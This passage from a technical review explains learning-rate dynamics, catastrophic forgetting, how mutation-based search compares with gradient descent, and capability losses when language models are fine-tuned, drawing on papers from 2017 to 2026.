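Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied what happens when the initial learning rate exceeds the limit. They began with a network simple enough to solve exactly. Its output is $f = u\cdot v/\sqrt n$, where $u$ and $v$ are lists of $n$ weights each, and training should bring the output to 0. Its curvature measure is $\lambda = (\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2)/n$. One gradient step changes the output and the curvature to

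$$f' = \left(1 - \eta\lambda + \frac{\eta^2 f^2}{n}\right) f, \qquad \lambda' = \lambda + \frac{\eta f^2}{n}\,(\eta\lambda - 4).$$

When $n$ is large and $f$ is small, the terms divided by $n$ have little effect, and the output grows or shrinks by the same factor as on the quadratic. It grows if the learning rate is above $2/\lambda$. Once $f^2$ is comparable to $n$, the curvature starts to change noticeably. If the learning rate is below $4/\lambda$, the curvature falls until the learning rate is no longer too high for it, and training then converges.

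In one example, $n = 1000$, the initial output is 1 and the initial curvature is 2. The learning rate is 1.5, above the quadratic limit of 1. The loss, half the squared output, rises from 0.5 to about 185 in five steps. By the sixth step the curvature has fallen to 0.56, below 1.33, the limit for stability at this learning rate. By the eleventh step the loss is lower than at the start, and it keeps falling towards zero. The curvature ends near 0.12.

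Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, because the weights leave a steep region and land in a flatter one. At learning rates above $4/\lambda$, the curvature grows instead and the loss diverges. They found the same three behaviours in deeper networks trained on a squared-error loss. In networks with ReLU nodes, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, the maximum usable learning rate was about $12/\lambda$, six times the quadratic limit. Performance was often best between the quadratic limit and this maximum, as in a test on small colour images from the CIFAR-10 data set.

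So a large step can sharply raise the loss and still lead to a better network. But this usually happens within about the first hundred steps, when a network trained from scratch has few abilities to lose. The loss recovers only on the data that training still uses. The catapult moves the weights to a different region, and if the network already had other abilities, nothing in these equations would restore any it lost.

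### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness, the highest curvature in any direction, during gradient descent on the whole data set at a fixed learning rate $\eta$. Even when sharpness started well below $2/\eta$, it rose during training until it reached that value. The quadratic calculation predicts that beyond this limit the weights oscillate more and more widely along the direction of highest curvature.

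The weights began to oscillate, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed near $2/\eta$, and the loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. Cohen and colleagues describe this behavior as typical of standard networks on CIFAR-10, except at very low learning rates.

In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in a function simple enough to analyse rigorously. The sharpness was often above the limit during training and ended just below it. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), work from 2023 proved why the swings do not keep growing. Near the limit, the third-order terms of the loss, which the quadratic approximation leaves out, create a feedback loop that lowers the sharpness. The catapult effect relies on a similar reduction in curvature.

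The 2026 paper derives the same $2/\eta$ threshold in a different way. It defines a function of two successive weight settings whose slope is zero exactly when a gradient step leads from one to the other, then compares this condition across consecutive steps to get the threshold. Researchers are still developing an explanation for the 2021 observation, which has held up.

Using a high learning rate on one task may thus protect it from damage by large steps in later training. At a rate of 0.01, sharpness can settle near 200, but at 0.1 it can settle only near 20. Mirzadeh and colleagues' upper bound on the damage from a later update of a given length is therefore ten times smaller at the higher rate. Watts and colleagues pursued a related idea by pretraining language models to reach flatter regions of the loss.

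The bound can be very loose, and the threshold $2/\eta$ applies to training on the whole data set at once. Engineers usually train on small random batches instead, often with optimisers that rescale each weight's slope, and the formula doesn't carry over directly to such runs.

### When the loss reveals the damage

McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic experiment includes a small test of whether keeping old data in training allows repair. Two of the ones facts, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, were also among the twos facts. Performance on even these two fell sharply in the first trials on the twos, but the network kept training on them and relearned them along with the rest of the twos. It received no further training on the other 15 ones facts, so it had no chance to relearn them. In their word-list experiment, a network trained on both lists together learned all the pairs without difficulty, so it had enough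 capacity for both.

These results fit the idea that training can repair damage that its loss still measures, but it may not do so without help. In the catapult experiments, the loss diverges above the maximum learning rate even though it measures the damage at every step.

In a less extreme example, Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) reported in *PaLM* that the loss spiked about 20 times while they trained a language model with 540 billion parameters, even though they capped the length of the gradient. After each spike, they went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before it and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. When they trained on the batches around a spike from a different saved copy, no spike occurred, so the spikes must have depended partly on the state of the weights.

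An average loss can also hide damage to rarely needed abilities. Suppose one training example in 10,000 requires a particular skill, and the loss on such examples rises by 2 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.0002, which is too little to notice among the fluctuations between batches. Training can repair the skill, but only when one of these examples comes up.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted a forgetting event each time an image classifier got a training example wrong after getting it right. The classifier forgot some images many times, even though it kept seeing them throughout training. About a third of the images in CIFAR-10 were never forgotten once learned. Much the same images were hard or easy to retain in networks with different designs. Keeping data in the mix therefore does not prevent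 a network from forgetting individual examples, but it gives the network repeated chances to relearn them.

Training can sometimes protect an ability even after the data that taught it are gone. The objective can include a substitute for the old data, such as EWC's penalty or Robins's random inputs, or the new data may teach the same skill.

Ruiz-Garcia (2022), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, trained a network with only 16 parameters on McCloskey and Cohen's sums. The network added binary numbers one digit at a time, applying the same learned rule at each position and carrying digits forward. It trained for 2,000 steps on the ones facts and then for 2,000 on the twos, and the loss on the ones kept falling while it trained on the twos. In the local damage formula, the slope term was negative because a step that improved the addition rule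 for one set of sums also improved it for the other.

When the network trained on one random sum at a time, with 50 steps for each, its error on other sums rose for about the first 400 steps, as it fitted each sum without finding the general rule. The error then fell steadily. In 70 repetitions with different starting weights, the error began to fall by about step 1,000 in most runs and by about step 5,000 in the slowest, and all of them eventually learned to add. This is strong evidence that a network's design can turn interference into improvement, but Ruiz-Garcia had built much of the structure of addition into the network beforehand.

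Ordinary networks may acquire such structure through training. French describes an experiment by McRae and Hetherington (1993), who first trained networks on a random sample from a domain with regular patterns. When the networks then learned more items from the same domain, catastrophic interference disappeared, presumably because the new items fitted patterns the networks had already learned. A pretrained language model starts fine-tuning in a similar position, but only for new data that resemble its pretraining text.

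## Mutation and gradient descent compared, 2017 to 2026

Large mutations usually fail in Fisher's model because their direction is random. Gradient descent computes which direction reduces the loss before changing the parameters, so Fisher's argument largely does not apply to the task being trained, though it still applies to other tasks. Mutation with selection also resembles gradient descent somewhat, because a search that makes small random changes and keeps the helpful ones follows the gradient on average.

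### A gradient step in Fisher's landscape

If the loss is $z^2/2$, where $z$ is the distance from the optimum, a gradient step points straight at the optimum. It therefore helps whenever it is shorter than $2z$, regardless of the number of traits, $n$. A random step has a reasonable chance of helping only if its length is about $z/\sqrt n$ or less, according to *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016).

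With 10,000 traits and a distance of 1 from the optimum, a gradient step of length 1 removes the whole loss of 0.5. A search that tries random mutations and keeps the helpful ones does best with mutations about 0.012 long. Each trial then lowers the loss by 0.00002 on average, about 25,000 times less than the gradient step. Random trials could instead be used to estimate the gradient, but *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) estimates that the number of trials needed grows as $n^2$ if the loss measurements are noisy.

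Fisher's landscape is unusually favorable to gradient descent because it curves equally in every direction. If the curvature were instead 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the weights were 0.01 from the optimum in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one, both slopes would be 1. The gradient step would then point 45 degrees away from the flat direction, where nearly all the remaining distance lies. A step longer than 0.056 would raise the loss, compared with a limit of about 2 in Fisher's landscape. Even the best step length would lower the loss by only 4%.

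A gradient step on a new task may be no more likely than a mutation of the same size to improve an old task that the loss doesn't measure. If the old task's optimum lies in a direction unrelated to the new one's, Fisher's formula gives the probability that the step helps the old task. For a network with 10,000 weights at distance 0.1 from the old task's optimum, that probability is 31% for a step of 0.001 and effectively zero for a step of 0.1.

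Gradient descent still has an advantage here, because it can make the same progress with a shorter step. Suppose the old task is at its optimum, so that any step of length $r$ raises its loss by $\tfrac12 r^2$. With 10,000 weights and the new task at distance 1, a typical helpful mutation of length 0.01 lowers the new loss by about 0.00005. A gradient step of length 0.00005 lowers it by the same amount and harms the old task 1/40,000 as much. The difference shrinks as training continues, and it disappears if both methods run until they solve the new task, because this landscape has only one optimum and both end there. A neural network usually has many solutions to a task, so the two methods can end in different places and do different amounts of damage.

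### Mutations scaled to each weight's sensitivity

For a long time, researchers who evolved neural networks mostly worked with tens or hundreds of weights. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen et al., 2017) explains why larger networks were difficult to evolve. Mutating only a few weights at a time takes very many generations to tune them all, but mutating thousands at once will probably break what the network already does. Weights also differ greatly in sensitivity. A change in an early layer affects every layer after it, while a change near the output affects fewer layers.

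Lehman and colleagues measured a mutation by how much it changed the network's outputs. They recorded a sample of the inputs the parent network received during its task, along with its outputs. A mutant's divergence is the squared difference between its outputs and its parent's, averaged over those inputs. In the simpler of their two methods, the program picks a random direction and adjusts the length of the mutation until the divergence reaches a chosen target. This scales every weight change by the same factor, so a few very sensitive weights can still cause most of the change in outputs.

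The second method rescales each weight's random change separately. The program computes the slope of each output with respect to each weight, averages the absolute slopes over the recorded inputs, and combines them into one sensitivity $s$ per weight. It then divides each weight's change by $s$. Suppose two weights have sensitivities of 10 and 0.1, and a mutation adds 0.1 to each. The first change shifts the output by 1 and the second by 0.01. After rescaling, the changes are 0.01 and 1, and each shifts the output by 0.1. The rescaled mutation is about seven times longer than the original but disturbs the output much less.

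These slopes are of the outputs, not the loss, so they predict how much a mutation will change the network's behaviour but not whether the change is an improvement. Selection still has to determine that. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used a similar measure of importance in elastic weight consolidation to slow changes to the weights that matter most to an old task.

In one experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved small recurrent networks to detect whether a sequence of four bits held an odd number of ones. Evolution with ordinary mutations solved the task in 17 of 20 runs, and evolution with sensitivity-scaled mutations solved it significantly faster. The researchers then mutated each finished network 50 more times with each method. The networks kept significantly more of their performance after scaled mutations, whichever method had produced them. This is the paper's most direct evidence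 that scaling mutations reduces damage, since the other experiments measured how often evolution found a solution.

The other results depended on how the program computed sensitivity. Averaging absolute slopes takes a lot of computation, so a variant that needs less sums the signed slopes, which can cancel if a weight raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others. In a robot maze task with a 16-layer network, only the absolute-slope variant succeeded in all 20 runs, and the signed-slope variant did no better than ordinary mutation. But in networks of 32, 64 and 101 layers on the same maze, with up to about a million weights, the signed-slope variant found significantly more solutions than ordinary mutation or a third variant based on curvature. In two further mazes, where networks of 20,000 to 26,000 weights learned from raw pixels, both the signed-slope and curvature variants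 beat ordinary mutation. Lehman and colleagues could not say which features of a task determine the best variant.

The recorded inputs all come from the task the network is evolving to do. A weight that doesn't affect the network's outputs on these inputs counts as insensitive and can change a lot, even if another ability depends on it. Protecting an old task this way would require some of that task's inputs, as rehearsal does.

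### How small mutations follow the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple form of mutation and selection is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise. Their procedure adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If $\sigma$ is small enough, only the part of the mutation that lies along the gradient affects the loss. Selection accepts the half of the mutations that point downhill, so the average movement per trial is

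$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

in the downhill direction. The rest of the mutation is sideways movement, which selection neither favours nor opposes. It averages to zero over many runs but remains in any single run as noise.

An accepted mutation can move the weights much farther in random directions than downhill. In a network with 7,489 weights and $\sigma = 0.001$, an accepted mutation is about 0.087 long but moves the weights downhill by only 0.0008 on average. Whitelam and colleagues used mutations to train an eight-layer network of this size to reproduce a sine curve. Individual runs scattered around the gradient descent result, and the average of 100 runs was almost identical to it. A network with 90 weights gave a similar result.

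The equivalence is exact only as $\sigma$ approaches zero. With larger mutations the network can still learn, but it follows a different path from gradient descent, and with very large ones learning takes impractically long. The proof also requires the loss to depend only on the weights and not vary randomly between measurements, and it covers one network that mutates repeatedly. More elaborate evolutionary methods, such as those that change the network's structure, may not follow the gradient.

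Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, reached a related result for searches that try many mutations and keep the best. As the number of trials grows and the step shrinks, the best mutation approaches the gradient step, if the loss is smooth and its slope isn't zero. The number of trials needed can be enormous. By their formula, a random direction has a one in four chance of lying within 60 degrees of the gradient when there are three weights, and about a one in 20 million chance when there are 100.

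This makes it puzzling that evolutionary methods have trained networks with millions or even billions of weights. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, suggests an answer. With one mutation per generation, the average change in the loss is

$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,|g| + \frac{\sigma^2}{4}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H ,$$

where $|g|$ is the length of the gradient and $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The first term is progress down the slope, and the second is the cost of the noise. At the best mutation size, the loss falls by $|g|^2/(2\pi\,\mathrm{tr}\,H)$ per generation. A gradient step with a learning rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the highest curvature, lowers it by roughly $|g|^2/\lambda_{\max}$. Mutation is therefore slower by a factor of

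$$2\pi\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,H}{\lambda_{\max}} .$$

The ratio $\mathrm{tr}\,H/\lambda_{\max}$ is the effective rank of the Hessian. It equals the number of weights if all curvatures are the same, but is much smaller if most directions are nearly flat, because random movement in those directions barely increases the loss. Orr had proposed an effective number of dimensions for Fisher's model for a similar reason.

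Whitelam cites measurements in which the $k$th largest curvature of a neural network's loss falls off roughly as $k^{-a}$, with $a$ between about 0.8 and 1.3. The formula then gives the following slowdowns.

| Exponent $a$ | One million weights | One billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal curvatures) | 6.3 million | 6.3 billion |
| 0.8 | 470 | 1,950 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 134 |
| 1.3 | 24 | 25 |

Simulations on quadratic losses followed this pattern closely as the number of weights grew over five orders of magnitude, but the formula's individual values are rough. For Fisher's landscape with 10,000 traits, it gives a slowdown of 63,000, compared with 25,000 from the direct calculation. The formula assumes that the Hessian stays fixed and that no direction curves downward, and real networks can violate both assumptions. Whitelam presents it as a plausible scaling argument, not a proof. The slowdown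 is relative to plain gradient descent, whereas engineers usually train large networks with optimisers that rescale each weight's slope.

Whitelam's equation concerns a single task, but it also gives a way to estimate the noise's effect on another. Random sideways movement raises an old task's loss by an average of $\tfrac14\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_{\text{old}}$ per generation, where $H_{\text{old}}$ is that task's Hessian. If the two tasks have the same total curvature and $\sigma$ has its best value for the new task, this damage equals the net progress on the new task. In this case, smaller changes cause fewer side effects for the same amount of learning. Halving $\sigma$ slows progress on the new task by a quarter and cuts the damage per unit of progress to a third.

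Gradient descent has no such noise term when it uses the whole data set, though following the new task's slope can still worsen performance on the old task. So two methods that follow the same average path can have different side effects, especially if directions that are flat for the new task are steep for the old one.

### Changing many weights at once

Forum discussions about AI often compare gradient descent with natural selection. The post *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* is about whether training produces algorithms that search for good solutions. One commenter on it argues that natural selection changes one thing at a time, so every change has to be useful by itself to spread. Gradient descent changes many weights together, so it could build a complex algorithm whose parts are useless until all are in place.

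The mathematics gives this argument little support. For a small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in the loss is approximately $-\eta\sum_i g_i^2$, where $g_i$ is the slope for weight $i$. Every weight that moves contributes its own reduction, as another commenter points out, so gradient descent tests for usefulness at an even finer scale than evolution does.

Suppose a network's output is the product $ab$ of two weights, and the target is 1. If both weights are zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves them unchanged. A small random mutation of both weights helps whenever they get the same sign, which happens half the time. If both weights start at 0.01, increasing either one slightly reduces the loss because the other is not zero, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 brings the product above 0.9 in about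 60 steps. Gradient descent can therefore build parts that depend on each other, but only if incomplete versions already reduce the loss a little.

For some functions, the gradient gives almost no guidance. *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (2025) considers functions that multiply a number by a constant $a$ and keep the remainder after division by $p$. Theorists measure how hard such a family is to learn by how much the gradient varies with the target function. If it barely varies, it provides almost no information about which value of $a$ is correct, however many weights a training step changes.

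The reply about separate usefulness also has a limit, since it holds only for small steps. When a large step combines changes that would each help separately, they can cancel each other's benefit. Suppose the output is $w_1 + w_2$, both weights are zero and the target is 1. Raising either weight by 1 would solve the task. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent raises both, and the output becomes 2, which is as wrong as before.

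Another reply is that a single mutation already has many effects. The pleiotropy that Wang and colleagues measured partly supports this, although most genes affected only a small share of the traits. A different commenter objects that the effects of different mutations usually add up, but this describes how mutations combine and leaves open how many traits each one affects. Selection doesn't strictly require every change to help, because mutations can also spread by chance, a process called neutral drift. The mutations in Lehman's and Whitelam's experiments also altered every weight, so changing everything at once isn't unique to gradient descent.

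One example from these debates shows that the two methods treat coupled parts differently. In it, a network contains two identical modules and a check that ruins the output if their results differ. An independent random change to both modules will almost certainly break the match. But if the modules affect the output equally, their slopes are equal, and gradient descent changes them in the same way. No smooth check can protect both modules from gradient descent in general. The slope of the output with respect to their shared value is the sum of its slopes with respect to each module. If both of those slopes were zero wherever the modules agree, the output would not depend on what the modules compute.

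Critics reply that this works only on paper, because the two modules will never match perfectly. Suppose the modules produce the numbers $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the loss is

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}-1\right)^2 + 50\,(f_1-f_2)^2 .$$

The curvature is 0.5 when the two numbers move together and 200 when they move apart, so gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below 0.01. At a rate of 0.02, each step multiplies any difference between the numbers by −3, so a difference of one millionth exceeds 1 within 13 steps. At rates below 0.01, halving the shared error takes at least 138 steps. Both sides are therefore partly right, because gradient descent can move the modules together, but the check slows it greatly.

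Mutation falls further behind gradient descent as more weights have to match. With 1,000 pairs of matching weights, there are 1,000 steep directions and the effective rank is also about 1,000. By Whitelam's formula, mutation is then roughly 6,000 times slower than gradient descent, which is already slow in this case. Mutation can still make progress if its steps are small enough that the improvement lowers the loss more than the mismatch raises it.

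### What each process tests

Equivalence results such as Whitelam's compare two ways of lowering the same loss. Another forum post, *genes did misalignment first*, refers to a similar write-up in which Oly Sourbut describes conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent give the same results. In practice, though, natural selection and fine-tuning also differ in what they measure.

Natural selection acts on a mutation's total effect on fitness, so a harmful side effect can persist if the benefit is larger. A mutation that raises fitness by 2% through better eyesight and lowers it by 1% through a weaker immune system still has an advantage of 1%. If the weaker immune system lowered fitness by 3%, the mutation would usually disappear. Fine-tuning on target data alone measures only the target loss, so an update that lowers that loss by 0.01 counts as an improvement even if it raises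 the loss on an old task by 0.5.

Kucharavy and colleagues define successful transfer as good performance on the old and new data combined. They argue that, if the old data far outnumber the new, most small changes to a well-trained model will be harmful or neutral by this measure. Ordinary fine-tuning considers only performance on the new data, so it can accept many changes that the combined measure would reject.

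This difference does not depend on whether the search uses gradients. Gradient descent with rehearsal penalizes worse performance on the old data included in training. A mutation-based search that scores only the new task does not, and fine-tuning with evolution strategies normally works this way. Natural selection also leaves some traits unprotected, because it protects a trait only to the extent that the trait affects reproduction in the environments the organisms encounter.

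The two processes also test changes over very different periods. *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* points out that a mutation has an organism's whole lifetime to affect its fitness, while a network update combines changes that each improve performance on one training example. The post infers that evolution favours general-purpose abilities more strongly than gradient descent does. A commenter replies that training averages over large batches, and that many optimisers carry over part of the previous updates, so changes that help only a few examples mostly cancel. This weakens the argument as it applies to the training data, but averaging more examples of the same kind gives no information about an ability that none of them requires.

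The two processes also change different things. The LessWrong user CuriousApe11 (2023) notes in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* that natural selection works on the brain's structure, initial state and learning rules, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure and learning rule engineers have already chosen. Pope (2023) explains in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that animals learn throughout their lives, but everything they learned disappears when they die. Only genetic changes reach the next generation, except in humans, who also pass on some knowledge through culture.

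Selection acts on a mutation in an animal that has had its whole life to learn to compensate for the mutation's effects. A fine-tuning update changes a network that has already been trained, and it can directly overwrite what the network learned earlier. Unless the network is trained further on the old tasks, it has no comparable chance to compensate.

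## Trade-offs found when language models were fine-tuned, 2022 to 2026

Companies usually fine-tune a language model several times before releasing it, and their customers often fine-tune it again. A pretrained model has many more abilities to lose than McCloskey and Cohen's adding network, but it rarely loses them as completely, so researchers have had to look more carefully for the damage.

### The alignment tax

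GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict web text, often failed to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned it in three steps to produce InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then had contractors rank the models' answers to 33,000 prompts, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring the answers.

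Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. But the reinforcement learning step worsened performance on several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues described this as an example of an "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities caused by training a model to behave as its users intend.

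Mixing two kinds of update greatly reduced these losses. One kind raised the reward, and the other, a form of rehearsal, made text from the original pretraining data more probable. The contractors liked the resulting models as much as the earlier ones. But this method requires pretraining data, which customers who fine-tune another company's model usually don't have.

Some side effects of InstructGPT's fine-tuning were beneficial. The model could follow instructions to summarise computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although the fine-tuning data contained very few examples of either.

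### Distorted features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) described how fine-tuning can do harm even with extremely small steps. Kumar and colleagues studied networks in which pretrained layers convert an input into features, and a new output layer, the head, uses those features for a new task. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning also trains the pretrained layers.

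The head usually starts with arbitrary weights, so in full fine-tuning the pretrained layers adjust to a head that is still wrong. This changes the features of inputs like the training examples more than those of unfamiliar inputs. The head then learns to use the changed features, so it fits the unfamiliar inputs poorly.

Full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on unfamiliar inputs, even in a network with three weights. Suppose the network computes the feature $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and multiplies it by a head weight $v$. After pretraining, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 1 and $v$ is 0. The new task is to output $x_1 + x_2$, but the only training example is the input (1, 0), with a target of 1. Linear probing, which trains only $v$, raises it to 1 and solves the task for every input. Full fine-tuning with very small steps ends at about $v = 0.79$ and $w_1 = 1.27$, with $w_2$ still at 1. The network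 is then correct on (1, 0) but outputs 0.79 instead of 1 on the unfamiliar input (0, 1). Full fine-tuning causes this error even though it changes the weights less, with an update of length 0.83 compared with 1 for linear probing.

Linear probing can't adapt the features to the new task, so it does worse than full fine-tuning on familiar inputs. Kumar and colleagues combined the two by training the head first and then the whole network. The head was then already close to correct when the pretrained layers began to change, and accuracy improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data. This method addresses a mismatch that arises when engineers add a new head, but language models usually keep their existing output layer during fine-tuning, so other causes must explain much of their forgetting.

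### Updates of low rank

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune large models cheaply. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA .$$

In LoRA, $r$ is the maximum rank of the update, and $\alpha$ scales the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The update can still change every entry in the matrix, and its norm can be large.

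*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, using both continued pretraining on billions of tokens and supervised fine-tuning on instructions. The following scores measure retention of earlier abilities, so higher is better.

| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 | 256 |
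| Code, SFT | 0.414 | 0.509 | 64 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.613 | 0.616 | 256 |
| Mathematics, SFT | 0.559 | 0.567 | 256 |

When models were fine-tuned on code, LoRA clearly reduced forgetting, and lower ranks reduced it more. On mathematics, LoRA with a rank of 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Longer training usually increased forgetting. Forgetting was mildest after training on mathematical web pages, which were mostly English sentences and so presumably resembled the pretraining text more than code did.

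*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well. The LoRA models forgot less of their original ability to predict text than the fully fine-tuned ones, so LoRA's advantage was not simply a result of learning less. But at high learning rates, some LoRA updates added many "intruder dimensions", which are prominent directions in the fine-tuned weight matrix that barely resemble any prominent direction in the pretrained one. These models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones, even though their updates were restricted to a low rank.

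Fine-tuning with plain LoRA can also cause a substantial absolute drop in performance on the original tasks, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports. The paper also tests a penalty, similar to elastic weight consolidation, that uses sample data to estimate each LoRA weight's importance. The penalty preserved roughly 4 percentage points more of the original performance than plain LoRA. Estimating importance from a broader range of data helped further, but stronger penalties slowed or reduced learning of the new task.

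Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, give a theoretical reason to expect update size to matter. They modelled tokens as particles that interact as they pass through a simplified language model, and treated LoRA as a disturbance to those interactions. Their analysis suggests a fairly abrupt change from retention to forgetting as the norm of the disturbance grows, and a similar change as the network gets deeper. Experiments supported the predicted trends, but the threshold in a real model can't be determined from the simplified one.

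In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested LoRA on a much wider range of abilities. They fine-tuned models on legal data and found that higher ranks improved legal performance but caused more forgetting. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ had the same effect at all three ranks they tried. They concluded that LoRA can be adjusted to learn more or forget less, but doesn't remove the conflict between the two.

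### Longer pretraining and sensitivity to change

The same update can damage one model more than another. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model more vulnerable to this damage. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily with more pretraining, but this pattern did not hold afterward.

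After supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a data set for training assistants, a language model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance after fine-tuning was about the same as that of a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this decline "catastrophic overtraining", although the measured differences were small.

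The result depended on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was trained to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its performance on the new task but also led to greater losses in its older abilities. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no overtraining effect. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The effect might therefore appear in the larger model after more pretraining, but these experiments don't establish that tokens per parameter is the right measure.

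Saved copies from one pretraining run also differ in learning rate, because engineers lower it as pretraining proceeds. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher values are worse.

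For the same amount of noise, perplexity rose more in models with longer pretraining. In the local damage formula, the slope term averages to zero, as it does for Fisher's random mutations, so a larger average rise from the same small noise implies greater total curvature. Because these models started with lower perplexity, their loss increased even more than the perplexity figures suggest.

Fine-tuning on mathematics, code and question answering at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Higher learning rates caused more damage and made extra pretraining counterproductive sooner. For example, suppose extra pretraining lowers a model's loss by 0.05 but doubles its curvature. An update that would have added 0.03 to the loss now adds 0.06, so the extra pretraining still lowers the final loss by 0.02. An update twice as large would have added 0.12 and now adds 0.24, so the extra pretraining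 raises the final loss by 0.07.

Springer and colleagues attribute the growing sensitivity to models gradually learning more features, and they derived both the sensitivity and the eventual decline in a simplified linear model. Restricting the size of fine-tuning updates can delay the decline, but it also restricts what the model can learn. In these experiments, larger updates caused more damage for a given model and task. However, an update size that is safe for one model may be too large for another, and a model's quality before fine-tuning is not a guide to how large an update is safe.

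### Right answers lost and gained

Most of these studies measured forgetting as a change in average scores. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead compared each model's answers to the same questions before and after training. They counted right answers that became wrong as forgetting, and wrong answers that became right as backward transfer.

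A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning might afterwards get 12 of those 70 wrong and 12 of the other 30 right. Its score is still 70%, but it has lost about a sixth of its original correct answers, and the new ones don't help a user who needed one of those.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. If each question has four options and the model picks at random when it can't answer, it will get about three wrong for every one it gets right by luck, so its 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky ones. Harmon and colleagues estimate the number of right answers lost by chance as the share of lucky answers before training times the share of wrong answers after it. Here that is 10% × 30%, or 3 of the 100 questions, so the corrected loss is 9 instead of 12. The correction to the gains is also 3.

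They applied this method to almost 30 combinations of models and training, using 12 public test sets. Some of the results, corrected for chance, are below.

| Training | Resulting model | Lost, % of questions | Gained, % of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
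| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning, small data set | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, large and varied data set | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, large code data set | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, large mathematics data set | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

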